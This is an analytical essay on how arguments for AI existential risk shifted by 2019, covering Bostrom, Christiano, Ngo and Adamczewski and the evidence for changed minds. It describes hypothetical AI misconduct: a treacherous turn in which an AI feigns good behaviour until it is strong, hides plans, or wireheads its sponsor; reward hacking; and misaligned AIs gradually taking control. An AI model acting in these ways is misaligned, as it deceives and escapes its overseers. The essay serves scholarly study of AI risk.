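# Changed minds or older reasons stated late: the 2019 shift in arguments for AI risk

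## The intelligence-explosion argument and the arguments that joined it by 2019

In this literature, arguments for AI risk are arguments that highly capable AI systems could cause human extinction or permanently end human control of the future. The best-known early version relies on an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems do the work of improving AI systems. The phrase comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. The most detailed treatment of the idea is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

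By 2019 several other arguments had joined Bostrom's, and some of them did not involve an intelligence explosion. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published on 25 May of that year, Tom Adamczewski (2019) separated the old arguments from the new. He sorted written arguments, and whether anyone's beliefs had changed is a separate question. That question is hard to investigate without knowing the parts of the older argument, because a person can give up one part and keep the rest.

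### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom starts with the *alignment problem*, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The usual comparison is with King Midas, who got exactly what he wished for. A system with a slightly wrong goal does little harm while it is weak, so Bostrom also has to explain how it could become strong enough to do serious harm, and why nobody would correct it before then.

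The explanation begins with a loop. An AI that is good at AI research improves itself or builds a better successor, and the successor is better still at the same research. This is *recursive self-improvement*. *The Problem*, a later statement of the same idea, traces the loop's speed to the digital form of AI, which makes quick redesign possible even after deployment. Bostrom models the process with one equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his fourth chapter for an online reading group, sets out as follows:

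Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. Whether the equation yields an explosion depends on how these two quantities change. If recalcitrance is constant and a human team applies steady effort, intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance is constant but the system supplies most of the effort itself, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as the system gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential.

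The *takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, instead calls a takeoff slow if it has no *discontinuity*, meaning a jump in capability far above the previous trend, even if it is very quick. The same takeoff could therefore be slow in Christiano's sense and moderate in Bostrom's, so two people who seem to disagree about speed may only be using "slow" differently.

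Bostrom's reasons for expecting a jump are mostly reasons to think that recalcitrance might be low near the human level. Cheap hardware may be lying unused, a system that can suddenly read may take in the whole internet in a short time, or one missing insight may arrive after everything else is in place. Some members of the reading group were not convinced. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, one participant asked why a system would not already have read most of the internet as a worse reader, before it reached human level. Another replied that the ability to use such resources might itself arrive suddenly, but conceded that this sudden arrival would then need an explanation. A further objection concerned scale. The objector, who called the case insufficient rather than false, said that effort on a project often rises when people get interested in it, but that this seldom makes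 the project a rival to the rest of the world.

A jump matters because it could put one project far ahead of its competitors. Katja Grace's (2014) reading-group summary *Superintelligence 7* gives Bostrom's definition of a *decisive strategic advantage*: technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project with that advantage could set up a *singleton*, a world with a single top-level decision-maker. The alternative is a *multipolar scenario*, in which many AI systems or actors compete. Which of them comes about depends largely on the gap between the leading project and the next. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before its nearest rival began, but the same lead would matter much less if takeoff lasted thirty years. Bostrom adds that even overlapping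 takeoffs can leave one winner, because when progress accelerates steeply, a project slightly behind in time may be far behind in capability.

Christiano disputed this part of the argument in a guest note to Grace's summary. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread because a small group with a technical lead still does research more slowly than everyone else together. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the world. That comes to ten trillion dollars' worth of output, which he called still only a modest fraction of the world's total. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most of the world by surprise, so the two disagreed much more about whether such changes would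 happen than about what would follow. Grace added a point that both sides can accept, which is that AI systems could outperform all of humanity in total and still give no one such an advantage if the copies worked for different owners.

People normally make a technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale, finding the fault and repairing it. A fast takeoff would leave no time for this, so humanity would have to rely on whatever preparations were already in place. A blogger's digest of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has the same title as the book, quotes him: "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost."

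Even with enough time for trials, their results may mislead. Bostrom gives a hypothetical example in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the book. Driverless vehicles and military robots have occasional accidents, which become rarer as engineers make the machines smarter. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer AI. A research group then tests a much more general system in a sealed environment, where it cooperates and shows good judgment, increasingly so as it becomes more intelligent. The group releases it, with catastrophic results. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough.

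He describes more than one way this could happen. The AI may deliberately behave well to build up strength. An AI that doesn't care about its own survival may malfunction in a reassuring way so that its engineers place more trust in a successor with similar goals. Or there may be no deception at first. Suppose an AI aims to make the project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best available method is to be helpful, charming and profitable. Then the AI becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it already has a decisive strategic advantage it can go ahead, and if not, it may hide the idea until nobody can stop it.

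The treacherous turn depends on the discontinuity more than it might appear to. A commenter on the extended summary of Adamczewski's essay explained that if progress were gradual, people would presumably see weaker systems try to deceive them and fail, or fail to hide their bad goals, long before any system could deceive them well. A sudden jump in capabilities would remove those early warnings.

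### Two arguments without a jump

Christiano used the name *prosaic AGI* for general AI that comes from scaling up known learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. *Prosaic alignment* is the work of aligning such a system. The argument for concern is that ordinary training can already produce the wrong goals, and that greater capability makes wrong goals more dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini from well after 2019, explains the mechanism through reinforcement learning, where designers reward a system for results and leave it to learn the method. The reward may be a poor stand-in for what the designers want. One system, trained on a boat-racing game with points as its reward, steered in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Even with a correct reward, a system can learn the wrong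 goal, because training cannot cover every situation. Another system learned to collect shields as protection against monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

None of this requires an AI that improves itself, a missing insight or a project that gets far ahead of the others. Researchers can also use some trial and error, because they can study misaligned behaviour in the systems they have. But the argument doesn't explain how a flawed system comes to hold dangerous amounts of power. Bales and colleagues list three routes: the system may be far more capable than any human, there may be very many cheap copies that cooperate, or people may hand over power voluntarily because the system is useful. An intelligence explosion would help bring about the first, but it has no special bearing on the third.

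The *gradual-failure argument*, which Christiano put in its best-known form in "What failure looks like" (March 2019), centres on that voluntary transfer. Humanity could lose control of the future through the wide deployment of misaligned AI, without any sudden jump. On Adamczewski's account, Christiano and Grace hold that if advanced AIs spread through the economy before anyone has solved the alignment problem, human values will eventually fade from prominence. No system needs a decisive strategic advantage over the others or has to conceal anything until the right moment. A commenter on Adamczewski's summary pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the most capable agent and the next most capable one, whereas gradual failure depends on the gap between AIs and humans, so it can happen even with ten thousand evenly matched AI systems.

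The weak point of the gradual-failure argument is that people might fix misalignment if it shows early and progress is gradual. The same commenter answered that a visible fault need not be easy to repair, and that a system may be "aligned enough" at low capability for people to go on using it. Another imagined years or decades of worsening accidents, with bitter disagreement over each, and some countries banning the research while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help. This commenter was fairly confident that a takeoff of 200 years would be slow enough, but increasingly unsure about anything faster. The gradual-failure argument therefore still relies on a weaker version of Bostrom's claim about trial and error, which is that people will have chances to correct the systems but may not manage to use them. This claim is as much about institutions and incentives as about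 machines, and it is harder to settle by reasoning about takeoff.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue from the research group AI Impacts, includes a similar argument, in which power passes to competent AIs with bad goals. One of the counterarguments it lists applies particularly well to the gradual version: corporations are also powerful, capable and not quite on humanity's side, so anyone making the argument needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The catalogue names Christiano and, for a 2014 text, Bostrom among the people who have discussed the argument favourably. Bostrom's inclusion is a first sign that people can't be neatly sorted into those who made the old arguments and those who made the new ones.

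### What Adamczewski found

Adamczewski did his work at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. In his extended summary, he identifies three features of the argument in *Superintelligence*: a focus on the alignment problem, the assumption of a discontinuity, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. He regards the discontinuity as crucial to the conclusion because the decisive strategic advantage, the failure of trial and error, and the treacherous turn all depend on it.

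In his account, Christiano and Grace keep the alignment problem but drop the discontinuity, and they are agnostic about whether the harms they foresee deserve the label "existential risk". Other writers drop the alignment problem too. He discusses three of their risks: people might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and competition might erode what humans value. None of these depends crucially on a discontinuity, and he thinks they are rarely existential in scale. He adds that the newer arguments are generally less detailed than the older ones. The commenter quoted above agreed, describing the newer arguments as spread over a few blog posts.

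His most important point for this history is that it is not always clear which of these arguments motivate the people who work on AI risk, and he asks them to say. He wants to know because the answer affects which research to do and how much money to spend on it, and because vagueness leads to misunderstandings with outsiders. The same uncertainty limits what we can conclude from his own sorting of the arguments. He reports that certain arguments "have recently become prominent", but an argument can become prominent long after its author came to believe it.

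Readers at the time found the categories slightly too neat. One pointed out that an early worry, whether an AI's values would stay stable while it modified itself, has nothing to do with sudden growth, while the supposedly recent worry about arms races draws on the expectation that a sudden gain will reward whoever moves first. Another thought Adamczewski had missed a common attitude. This reader's impression was that many people moved by the discontinuity argument considered a discontinuity less than 50% likely, perhaps much less, but still worth preparing for. The reader did not know how many such people there were. If there were many, someone who said in 2019 that a discontinuity was improbable might not have changed their mind.

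### Three meanings of "abandoning the intelligence explosion"

The phrase can cover three different claims, and evidence that someone held one of them is not evidence for the others.

Someone who denies that AI will speed up AI research rejects the intelligence explosion in its literal sense. In terms of Bostrom's equation, the effort then stays mostly human, and there is no feedback loop. This denial is also the furthest from anything in Adamczewski's summary, which attributes it to neither Christiano nor Grace.

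Someone can deny a discontinuity and still expect the loop. Suppose that AI systems do most of the research and that capability, on some measure, doubles every year for ten years. The systems at the end are about a thousand times as capable as those at the start, without a jump at any point. A rival six months behind the leader has about 70% of the leader's capability throughout. That is an explosion by any ordinary standard, but nothing in it gives the leader control of the world. The claim of a discontinuity is harder to pin down because the word can mean different things. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces many disagreements about AI safety to different assumptions on this point. A commenter there objected that whether an event looks discontinuous depends on the observer's timescale, information and expertise.

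Someone may instead deny that the case for concern needs either AI-driven research or a jump. This claim makes no prediction about whether either will happen. A person could think an intelligence explosion 90% likely and still hold that misaligned AI would be dangerous without one. In their survey, Bales and colleagues treat the danger of power-seeking AI and the intelligence explosion as separate arguments, with the explosion giving one reason to expect systems capable enough to be dangerous. An author who publishes an argument without a discontinuity is committed only to the claim that the case for concern doesn't need one. Adamczewski writes that Christiano and Grace "drop" the assumption, which could mean that they think a jump unlikely or only that they find it unnecessary. His summary gives no probabilities from either of them that would settle which he means.

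## Three explanations of the shift and the evidence that separates them

Four months before Adamczewski published his essay, Richard Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, counted six separate arguments for the same conclusion. He had just attended a conference on beneficial AI, where the variety of people's reasons for working on safety struck him. Until then he had taken the different lines of thought for facets of one idea. Now he thought that a person could believe any one of the six without believing the others:

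1. *Maximisers are dangerous.* A superintelligent AI will pursue some goal to the utmost, nobody can write down a goal that captures human values, and the AI will become too capable too quickly for anyone to correct it.
2. *The target loading problem.* Even people who knew exactly what they wanted from an AI would not know how to build one that tries to do it.
3. *The prosaic alignment problem.* Prosaic AGIs come to dominate the economy, competition punishes anyone who slows down to align them, and humans lose the ability to correct them.
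4. *The human safety problem.* No human would use absolute power well over very long periods, so an AI that faithfully carries out human values is not enough.
5. *Misuse and vulnerabilities.* People may use obedient AI to build weapons or entrench a dictatorship, and bugs or hackers may turn large AI-run projects into catastrophes.
6. *Large impacts.* AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and may make humans the second most intelligent species, so it is worth finding out how to influence the result.

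Ngo attributed the maximiser argument to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and called it their main thesis when they founded the field. It is the only one of the six arguments in which he mentions a very rapid rise in intelligence. He allowed that this rise could come from recursive self-improvement or simply from more hardware, so his version of the argument does not strictly need an intelligence explosion.

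The number six has limited significance. Ngo later added a note to one copy of the post saying that he had come to see the maximiser argument, target loading, prosaic alignment and the "second species" idea as facets of one core argument. If they are, a researcher who moved from one to another did not acquire a fundamentally new reason. How much the field's reasons changed depends partly on how finely one divides them.

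### Four changes and three explanations

Near the end of the post, Ngo originally wrote that if "your conclusions remain the same" while your reasons for them change, that is a warning sign of motivated cognition, or reasoning towards a conclusion you already want to reach. Wei Dai, who had taken part in these discussions since the early days, thought this was unfair to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, because in his view many of the other arguments had been present from the start. Ngo apologised, explained that he had meant to assess the field as a whole, and rewrote the sentence to refer to "the conclusions of a field" and "the reasons given" for them. The reasons given in a field can change without anyone in it changing their mind, whereas a person whose own reasons change has changed their mind at least in part.

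Ngo then listed what he thought had changed over the previous decade. Researchers were much more concerned about target loading, and they considered prosaic alignment both more important and more tractable. They had also criticised the use of coherence arguments, which hold that a rational agent must act as if it were maximising some quantity, to predict that an AI would pursue long-term goals insatiably. They focused less on recursive self-improvement as a source of danger and more on what happens when hardware scales up. Ngo also believed that a greater percentage of them expected a slow takeoff. Readers can check the changes in focus against published research, but the percentage is harder to check, and Ngo cited no survey for it. He called himself a newcomer with a very limited perspective and invited corrections.

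He offered three explanations, which do not exclude one another. He labelled them A, B and C, but names are easier to follow:

- *Change of membership* (A). The original proponents kept their views. New people entered the field because of the original arguments, then disagreed with them and developed others.
- *Change of mind* (B). Some of the original proponents significantly changed their views.
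- *Belated articulation* (C). Readers misinterpreted the original proponents, or the proponents overemphasised some of their beliefs at the expense of others, and what changed was only the emphasis.

Ngo had no strong view on how much each explanation contributed, though he would have been surprised if any one of them was primarily responsible for all four changes. A commenter, Vaniver, thought the shift was mostly one of emphasis, with small amounts of the other two, because successes in narrow AI had made it more plausible that people could build all the components of a superintelligence directly. If an AI needs five cognitive modules to take over the world instead of five hundred, we no longer have to assume that it builds most of them itself. Earlier arguments had relied on recursive self-improvement to get from what humans could build to what would be dangerous, and that gap now looked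 smaller.

This mechanism is plausible, but it does not fit neatly under belated articulation. If narrow AI successes persuaded someone around 2016 that self-improvement was unnecessary, that person gained a new reason and did not have to give up the old one. Ngo's three explanations do not easily cover this case. From the outside, someone who has added a reason looks much like someone who has finally written down an old one, and the two differ only in when the belief began.

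Ngo's version of change of membership has a similar complication. His newcomers joined because of the original arguments and then disagreed with them. A student who found *Superintelligence* convincing in 2014 and unconvincing by 2017 has changed their mind, although none of the founders has. Whether this counts as a change of membership or a change of mind depends on when the student joined the field, and people seldom join at a single moment. A commenter on Adamczewski's essay suggested a variant in which nobody has to join or change their mind. In 2010 some people surely thought the main risk from AI was its use by bad people. They may have believed this throughout, and by 2019 others may have begun to count them as part of the field.

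### What a change of reasons would prove

David Moss, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, saw no sign in Ngo's post that people had found their original reason weak and switched to another while keeping the belief, though he accepted that this would look bad. He suggested that the conclusion might have several sufficient reasons, as one would expect if powerful agents are dangerous in more than one way, and that some of the six arguments are so similar that a person could move between them just by thinking more clearly. Another commenter proposed that a good outcome has several necessary conditions, and that each researcher worries about whichever seems hardest to meet.

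Ngo had made a similar concession in the post itself, using a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried about deliberate use, accidental use, an unexpectedly large chain reaction or political instability. Opponents of the bomb might have had motives as varied as those of AI safety advocates, and the overall worry would still have been reasonable. But Ngo did not think that Moss's account covered everything. He replied that newer safety researchers seemed to him to consider intelligence explosions less likely, although a rapid rise in intelligence was a key component of the maximiser argument. Such researchers doubt part of an old reason as well as holding an additional one.

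Ngo told Dai that none of the three explanations reflected badly on anyone, since nobody gets everything right the first time. But he thought that change of membership and change of mind would each be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, after adjusting for the size of the field. Dai replied that even an important field would have some of these changes, so only more than one would expect from such a field could count against it. Ngo disagreed, saying that the expected amount "is not a special point".

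An example with invented numbers shows how both could be right. Suppose that a person starts out 80% confident that AI safety is important. Call it turnover when a field's reasons change because people change their minds or because newcomers disagree. The person thinks that little, some and a lot of turnover have the following probabilities:

| Turnover | Probability if the field is important | Probability if it is not | Confidence after learning the amount |
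|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 30% | 10% | 92% |
| Some | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| A lot | 20% | 40% | 67% |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. If there is a lot of turnover, the two possibilities have weights of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the first has a probability of 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

A person who has never thought about turnover, and now learns that there has been some, stays at 80%. Dai had this case in mind. Someone who had assumed there was little turnover may be at 92%, and should drop to 80% on learning that there was some, even though some turnover is the most likely amount for an important field. Ngo was in this second position. He had found more shifts than he thought there were, inferred more turnover than he had assumed, and lowered his confidence slightly. He said his opinion of the original arguments moved from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good".

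Dai then realized that he had misread Ngo. He had thought Ngo meant that anyone who learns that turnover exists should become less confident. He agreed that people should become less confident if they find more turnover than they had believed there was over the same period. This settled the principle but not the size of the effect, which depends on how much more turnover one expects in an unimportant field than in an important one. If the two columns of probabilities were the same, turnover would be no evidence. Neither Dai nor Ngo put a number on the difference.

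How much the turnover counts against the older arguments depends on how the newcomers came to the field. In a separate forum discussion, one participant held that the shift counted against the older arguments even if different people were now doing the arguing, since they would have repeated those arguments if they had found them convincing. Another replied that a researcher who writes about a problem missing from *Superintelligence* gives no evidence that the book is wrong. The reply seems right for researchers who are only adding to the list of problems. The first participant's argument has some force for newcomers who studied the older arguments and rejected them, but almost none for those who came to the field by another route and never examined them.

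### How the average can move when nobody changes view

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 18 of a field's 20 researchers accept the intelligence-explosion argument. Then 80 newcomers join, and 20 of them accept it. The number of supporters has risen from 18 to 38, but their share of the field has fallen from 90% to 38%, even though none of the original supporters changed their minds.

An outsider who reads only new publications would get an even stronger impression of retreat. If the original 20 have already made their case and publish nothing that year, while each newcomer writes one essay, only 20 of the 80 new essays, or 25%, will accept the argument. The outsider would naturally conclude that researchers had abandoned the intelligence explosion, even though none of them had.

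The same 38% could also have a different history. Perhaps only 12 of the original 20 members still accept the argument, while 26 of the newcomers do. Six of the original members would then have changed their minds. Departures can also hide changes of mind. If 10 of the original 18 supporters give up the argument and leave the field for that reason, and nobody joins, 8 of the remaining 10 members accept it. The share falls only from 90% to 80%, although more than half of the supporters have abandoned the argument. Figures for the whole field cannot distinguish these histories, so one has to follow the same people over time, which in a field this small means looking at individuals.

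### What counts as evidence, and how it misleads

To show that a person changed their mind, we need an earlier statement that accepts a claim and a later one that rejects the same claim or gives it much less confidence. Ideally, both would give numerical probabilities. A later statement that the case for concern does not *need* an intelligence explosion is not enough. Belated articulation requires an earlier trace of the later reason, preferably from before there was any shift to explain. Even then, a passing remark shows that the author had thought of the reason, but not how much it mattered to them. A change of membership requires that newcomers' views differ from those of older members, whose own views stayed roughly the same.

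Dated texts are the best evidence for most of this, because later events cannot influence what someone wrote beforehand. But a publication date shows only the latest time by which the author had an idea, and the idea may have come from someone else. Adamczewski wrote his essay in February 2019 and published it unchanged in May, because he was starting a new job. He also said that many of its ideas came from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, who must have had them even earlier.

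Writers also revise texts after posting them. Ngo's sentence about motivated cognition is a small example. The copy he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 January 2019 has the revised wording, and the original survives because Dai quoted it in his reply. An archived copy or a contemporary quotation is better evidence of what someone believed on a particular day than the current page is.

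What people write about is also an imperfect guide to what they believe. A participant in the forum discussion of the older arguments thought that work on some of Bostrom's problems had dwindled partly because it was unproductive, and partly because there were now well-funded organisations with incentives to show tangible progress on other problems. A researcher at such an organisation might publish nothing on recursive self-improvement for five years and still expect it to happen. The disappearance of a topic from someone's writing is therefore poor evidence that they changed their mind, and an explicit statement about the topic is still needed.

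Silence about other people's arguments is just as hard to interpret. In a comment comparing research programmes, Dai worried that Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because it had received less scrutiny. He estimated that it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Various people, some of them at MIRI, had apparently looked into Christiano's ideas without writing down their criticisms. Someone who relied on published work would have missed those objections, and might later have mistaken their first publication for a change of opinion.

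*Private documents* can fill such gaps if their owners eventually release them. One commenter on Adamczewski's essay guessed that it was a Google Doc that people had already discussed at length in private. The commenter thought some of its open questions had fairly obvious answers, but couldn't know whether nobody had suggested them to Adamczewski or he had found them unconvincing. The guess was reasonable, because Adamczewski thanks thirteen people for help with earlier versions, including Ngo and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, whom Ngo had also thanked for feedback on his own post. The two early-2019 accounts of the shift therefore come from overlapping circles, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

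People's private statements can differ in substance from their public ones. In another discussion, a forum member who had seen a small sample of unpublished documents on AI governance reported that they all seemed to assume that a reasonable investment in research could make advanced AI both safe and competitive. Technical researchers were openly doubting this at the time. The forum member also knew of a safety researcher who privately admitted having little idea how the work would eventually contribute to safe, competitive AI, but had apparently never said so publicly. If such differences are common, some apparent changes of mind are only changes in what people were willing to publish.

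Private material is also imperfect evidence, because its owners choose what to release and people may use a draft to try out positions they do not hold. The published Discord conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which Nate Soares of MIRI moderated, come with an unusually good statement of how they were edited. They are a complete record of several channels, with corrected typos, a handful of reworded sentences and some added formatting. But MIRI created the channels for these discussions, so the participants were setting out their positions for colleagues. The conversations are good evidence of what the participants thought at the time, but they took place after 2019, so anything in them about earlier beliefs is a recollection.

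*Self-reports* are often the only evidence of which argument moved someone, but they are most reliable about a person's current views. In a special edition of the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, Shah summarised interviews that AI Impacts had held with four researchers, including himself. All four were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments and thought discontinuities relatively unlikely. The interviews are direct evidence of what the four believed at the time, but they don't show whether any of them had ever believed otherwise. AI Impacts had also picked them because they were optimistic that AI safety would be solved by default, so their views can't be used to estimate opinion in the field.

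Self-reports are weaker evidence about the past, because people tend to remember their earlier opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Ngo touched on this when he compared nuclear weapons and remarked that some early worries must have been credible at the time and seem silly now only with hindsight. A person who once found such a worry persuasive may later have trouble believing it. This bias favours reports of belated articulation, so someone can honestly say "I always had other reasons" and still be mistaken. That is also more comfortable to say than "I was wrong". Self-reports can also be biased the other way, since many people in this community admire a change of mind, as Ngo did in his reply to Dai, and someone may describe a modest adjustment as a conversion. A self-report deserves more trust if it includes a date and what prompted the change, and agrees with something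 the person wrote at the time.

Joining dates are easy to find but hard to interpret. A person may have read the arguments and formed an opinion on them years before taking a first job at a safety organisation, and may have published a first essay later still. Depending on which of these counts as joining, the same person can be classed as a newcomer who never accepted the intelligence-explosion argument or as an early believer who gave it up.

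## Paul Christiano's essays of 2014 and 2016

Belated articulation, one of Ngo's three explanations, is well documented in Paul Christiano's case. Many readers came across the gradual-failure argument in his "What failure looks like" (2019), but he had published much of it on a personal blog in 2014. Filan (2021), introducing an interview with Christiano, says that Christiano finished his PhD in learning theory in 2017. Christiano then worked on alignment at OpenAI and later at the Alignment Research Center. He therefore wrote the 2014 and 2016 essays before finishing his doctorate, and he was not new to the subject when others noticed the shift.

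### Three predictions about human-level AI

In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), Christiano gave human-level AI more than a one-in-five chance of arriving in his lifetime and described what he considered its most important effects. Economic growth would accelerate, probably by a factor of ten or more. Human wages would fall, probably very far, and human values would no longer be the only thing shaping the future.

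The prediction about values is the one that matters for AI risk. Christiano began by distinguishing processes that aim at something from processes that don't. Shifting tectonic plates, bottles piling up in landfills and even an asteroid that might kill everyone push the future in more or less random directions, whereas people consistently push it towards what they want. He found this reassuring because it meant that if humanity survived, the world would end up roughly as people wanted it.

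Christiano saw the feeble beginnings of a competing force in organisations such as PepsiCo. He wrote that it would be surprising to find PepsiCo controlling 30% of the world's resources and using them for a corporate mission that no human cared about. The company is tied to human interests because it consists of people with a legal duty to other people. An automated company might lose that tie and go on maximising profit, which is often useful to society but has no value in itself. Society might find a way to make such companies pursue profit only where this served people, but Christiano thought that sounded complicated and would not confidently predict the outcome.

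People might try to keep control by managing the AI systems directly. Christiano asked his readers to imagine a minority of 7 billion humans managing the equivalent of 7 trillion knowledge workers, and then of 70 trillion. Even if all 7 billion took part, each would supervise a thousand workers, and later ten thousand, while the workers became steadily better at planning than their supervisors. The AI systems left alone would outnumber and outperform the closely managed ones.

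Christiano also didn't expect much resistance. He thought that most people do not much care whether the owners of resources share their long-term values, and that machines could make a plausible case that they deserve equal moral standing. He ended by worrying that our descendants might maximise "uninteresting values we happened to give them because they were easily specified" and useful at the time.

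This is recognisably the gradual-failure argument. Christiano wrote that "None of these changes are likely to occur in discrete jumps." He expected wages to start falling long before everyone became unemployable, and organisations' ability to pursue their own goals to grow continuously with automation.

It is less clear how much the argument mattered to Christiano. He called the prediction about values more speculative than the other two, gave no probability for it, and thought coordination was more likely to prevent this outcome than to prevent fast growth or falling wages. But he also considered the prediction the most important of the three from a long-run humanitarian perspective, and the one he felt most strongly about. This ranking shows that he cared about it in 2014, but not that it first drew him to AI risk.

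### The date of the essay

Sources give different dates for Christiano's essay. A reprint from effectivealtruism.org, stored by the web-capture service urlscan, is dated 23 August 2013. The essay's bibliographic entry gives 23 August 2014 and lists his blog, *Rational Altruist*, as the place of publication.

The essay's text supports the 2014 date. In the passage on wages, Christiano mentions that "Humans need not apply", a fifteen-minute YouTube video about automation and employment, has been making the rounds recently. On Sunday 17 August 2014, Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, reported that the video had gone up on Thursday and already had 1.5 million views. The reprint dated 2013 contains the same reference to the video. Christiano could have published the essay in 2013 and added the reference later, but then it would be an odd coincidence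 that both dates fall on 23 August, so a slip in the year is much more likely.

Christiano edited the essay at some point, so an undated copy could contain later changes. An excerpt that a website for donors took from his version on Medium, a blogging platform, gives the chance of human-level AI in his lifetime as more than one in four, where other copies have one in five. But the sentence about discrete jumps very probably dates from August 2014, because it appears in the same version as the reference to a "recent" video.

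### An explosion without a jump

Christiano predicted something very like an intelligence explosion in the same essay, so the sentence about jumps should not be read as rejecting one. He started from what he called the stereotyped story, in which a year of human research halves the cost of doing a task by machine. If AI takes over the research and a year of its work also halves the cost, the same money then buys twice as much research, so the next halving takes six months, the one after that three, and so on. The series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … adds up to 12 months, so the rate of progress becomes infinite within a year.

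Christiano thought reality was very unlikely to be so simple, but he found the basic conclusion quite plausible. The simple account would stop holding once further research brought diminishing returns, or once making research cheaper no longer made it faster, but he expected this to happen only very far past the human level. He therefore thought the most likely outcome was "a period of fast progress which ends only once society looks unrecognizably different".

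He had two further reasons to expect fast growth, and neither relied on better AI research. The first was that, even with no new technology, an economy that can replace workers with robots can grow as fast as robots build more robots, which is much faster than the human population grows. The second was economic history. The economy took more than 1,500 years to double about ten thousand years ago, around 150 years in the seventeenth century, and around 15 in the twentieth. He thought this trend showed that much faster growth should not surprise anyone, though he did not think extending it gave a reliable forecast, especially as growth had departed from it over the previous fifty years.

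In 2014 Christiano expected AI to speed up AI research but did not expect a jump. He imagined four-year periods with more change than the previous two hundred years, and even change this fast can be a slow takeoff in the terminology he later used. The 2014 essay does not support any reader in 2019 who took his gradual scenario as a sign that he had stopped expecting an intelligence explosion.

The sentence about jumps is also narrower than it may seem. It refers to changes in growth, wages and the influence of human values, whereas a discontinuity is a jump in what AI systems can do. The two are connected, since a jump in capability would probably have sudden effects. Christiano's guest note for Grace's reading group, also from 2014, is more direct evidence about discontinuities, because in it he wrote that a jump big enough for one team to outcompete the world was unlikely.

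Christiano credited the economist Robin Hanson, who had speculated about an economy of human emulations (people's minds running on computers), with prominent earlier versions of the predictions about growth and wages. He had picked up many of the detailed points from Carl Shulman, and he thought most of them were much older. Both men had been discussing AI since at least late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, and Shulman contributed guest posts. Christiano's credits suggest that parts of the essay had circulated before 2014. They are weaker evidence that the ideas about losing human control had circulated by then, because he names Hanson only for growth and wages and does not specify which points came from Shulman.

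### Why influence might not come back

Three months earlier, in *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (2014), Christiano had considered whether people could take back influence that machines with the wrong values had gained gradually, a question the August essay mostly skips. He answered that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives might last for a very long time.

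Christiano used a deliberately naive model of wealth in which current resources produce future ones, and whoever controls the former also controls the latter. He divided resources by the values they serve rather than by owner, and these values could be anything from utilitarianism to one politician's self-interest. Some values favor spending now and others favor investing for the future. Gradually, nearly all resources come to serve the values that favor investing. From then on all holdings grow at the same rate, so a set of values with 1% of the world's resources keeps that share.

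The model obviously does not fit the world so far. Christiano's main explanation was that the most important resources are people, and nobody can control the next generation of people. Children do not reliably share their parents' values. Someone with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's output, because most output goes to wages, and governments tax or redistribute part of what is left. The owner also has to rely on managers with slightly different values, and eventually dies.

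Machines could remove all of these obstacles. Their owners could probably, in time, set the values of new machines directly. If machines did all the work, someone with 1% of all resources would own about 1% of the machines and so would also receive about 1% of the income from labour. Machines with political representation could resist redistribution. An owner could also appoint a machine manager that shared the owner's values exactly and might stay in the role indefinitely.

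Most of this argument would apply equally to machines that faithfully serve human owners. Christiano raised the danger near the end, where he suggested that influence might also shift during the transition, perhaps largely to machines with alien values. He borrowed Bostrom's distinction between a world that ends with a bang and one that ends with a whimper, in which no single catastrophe happens but humanity still loses much of its potential for good. He called his general conclusion plausible "though very far from certain".

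In May Christiano explained why machines with uninteresting values might keep the resources they controlled, and in August he described how they could come to control them. The essays are not independent evidence, since he wrote both within a few months, but together they make it hard to dismiss the August passage as a stray thought. He published the May essay on 14 May 2014, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out that summer, so an early version of the supposedly newer argument appeared before the most detailed version of the older one.

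### What he thought before 2014

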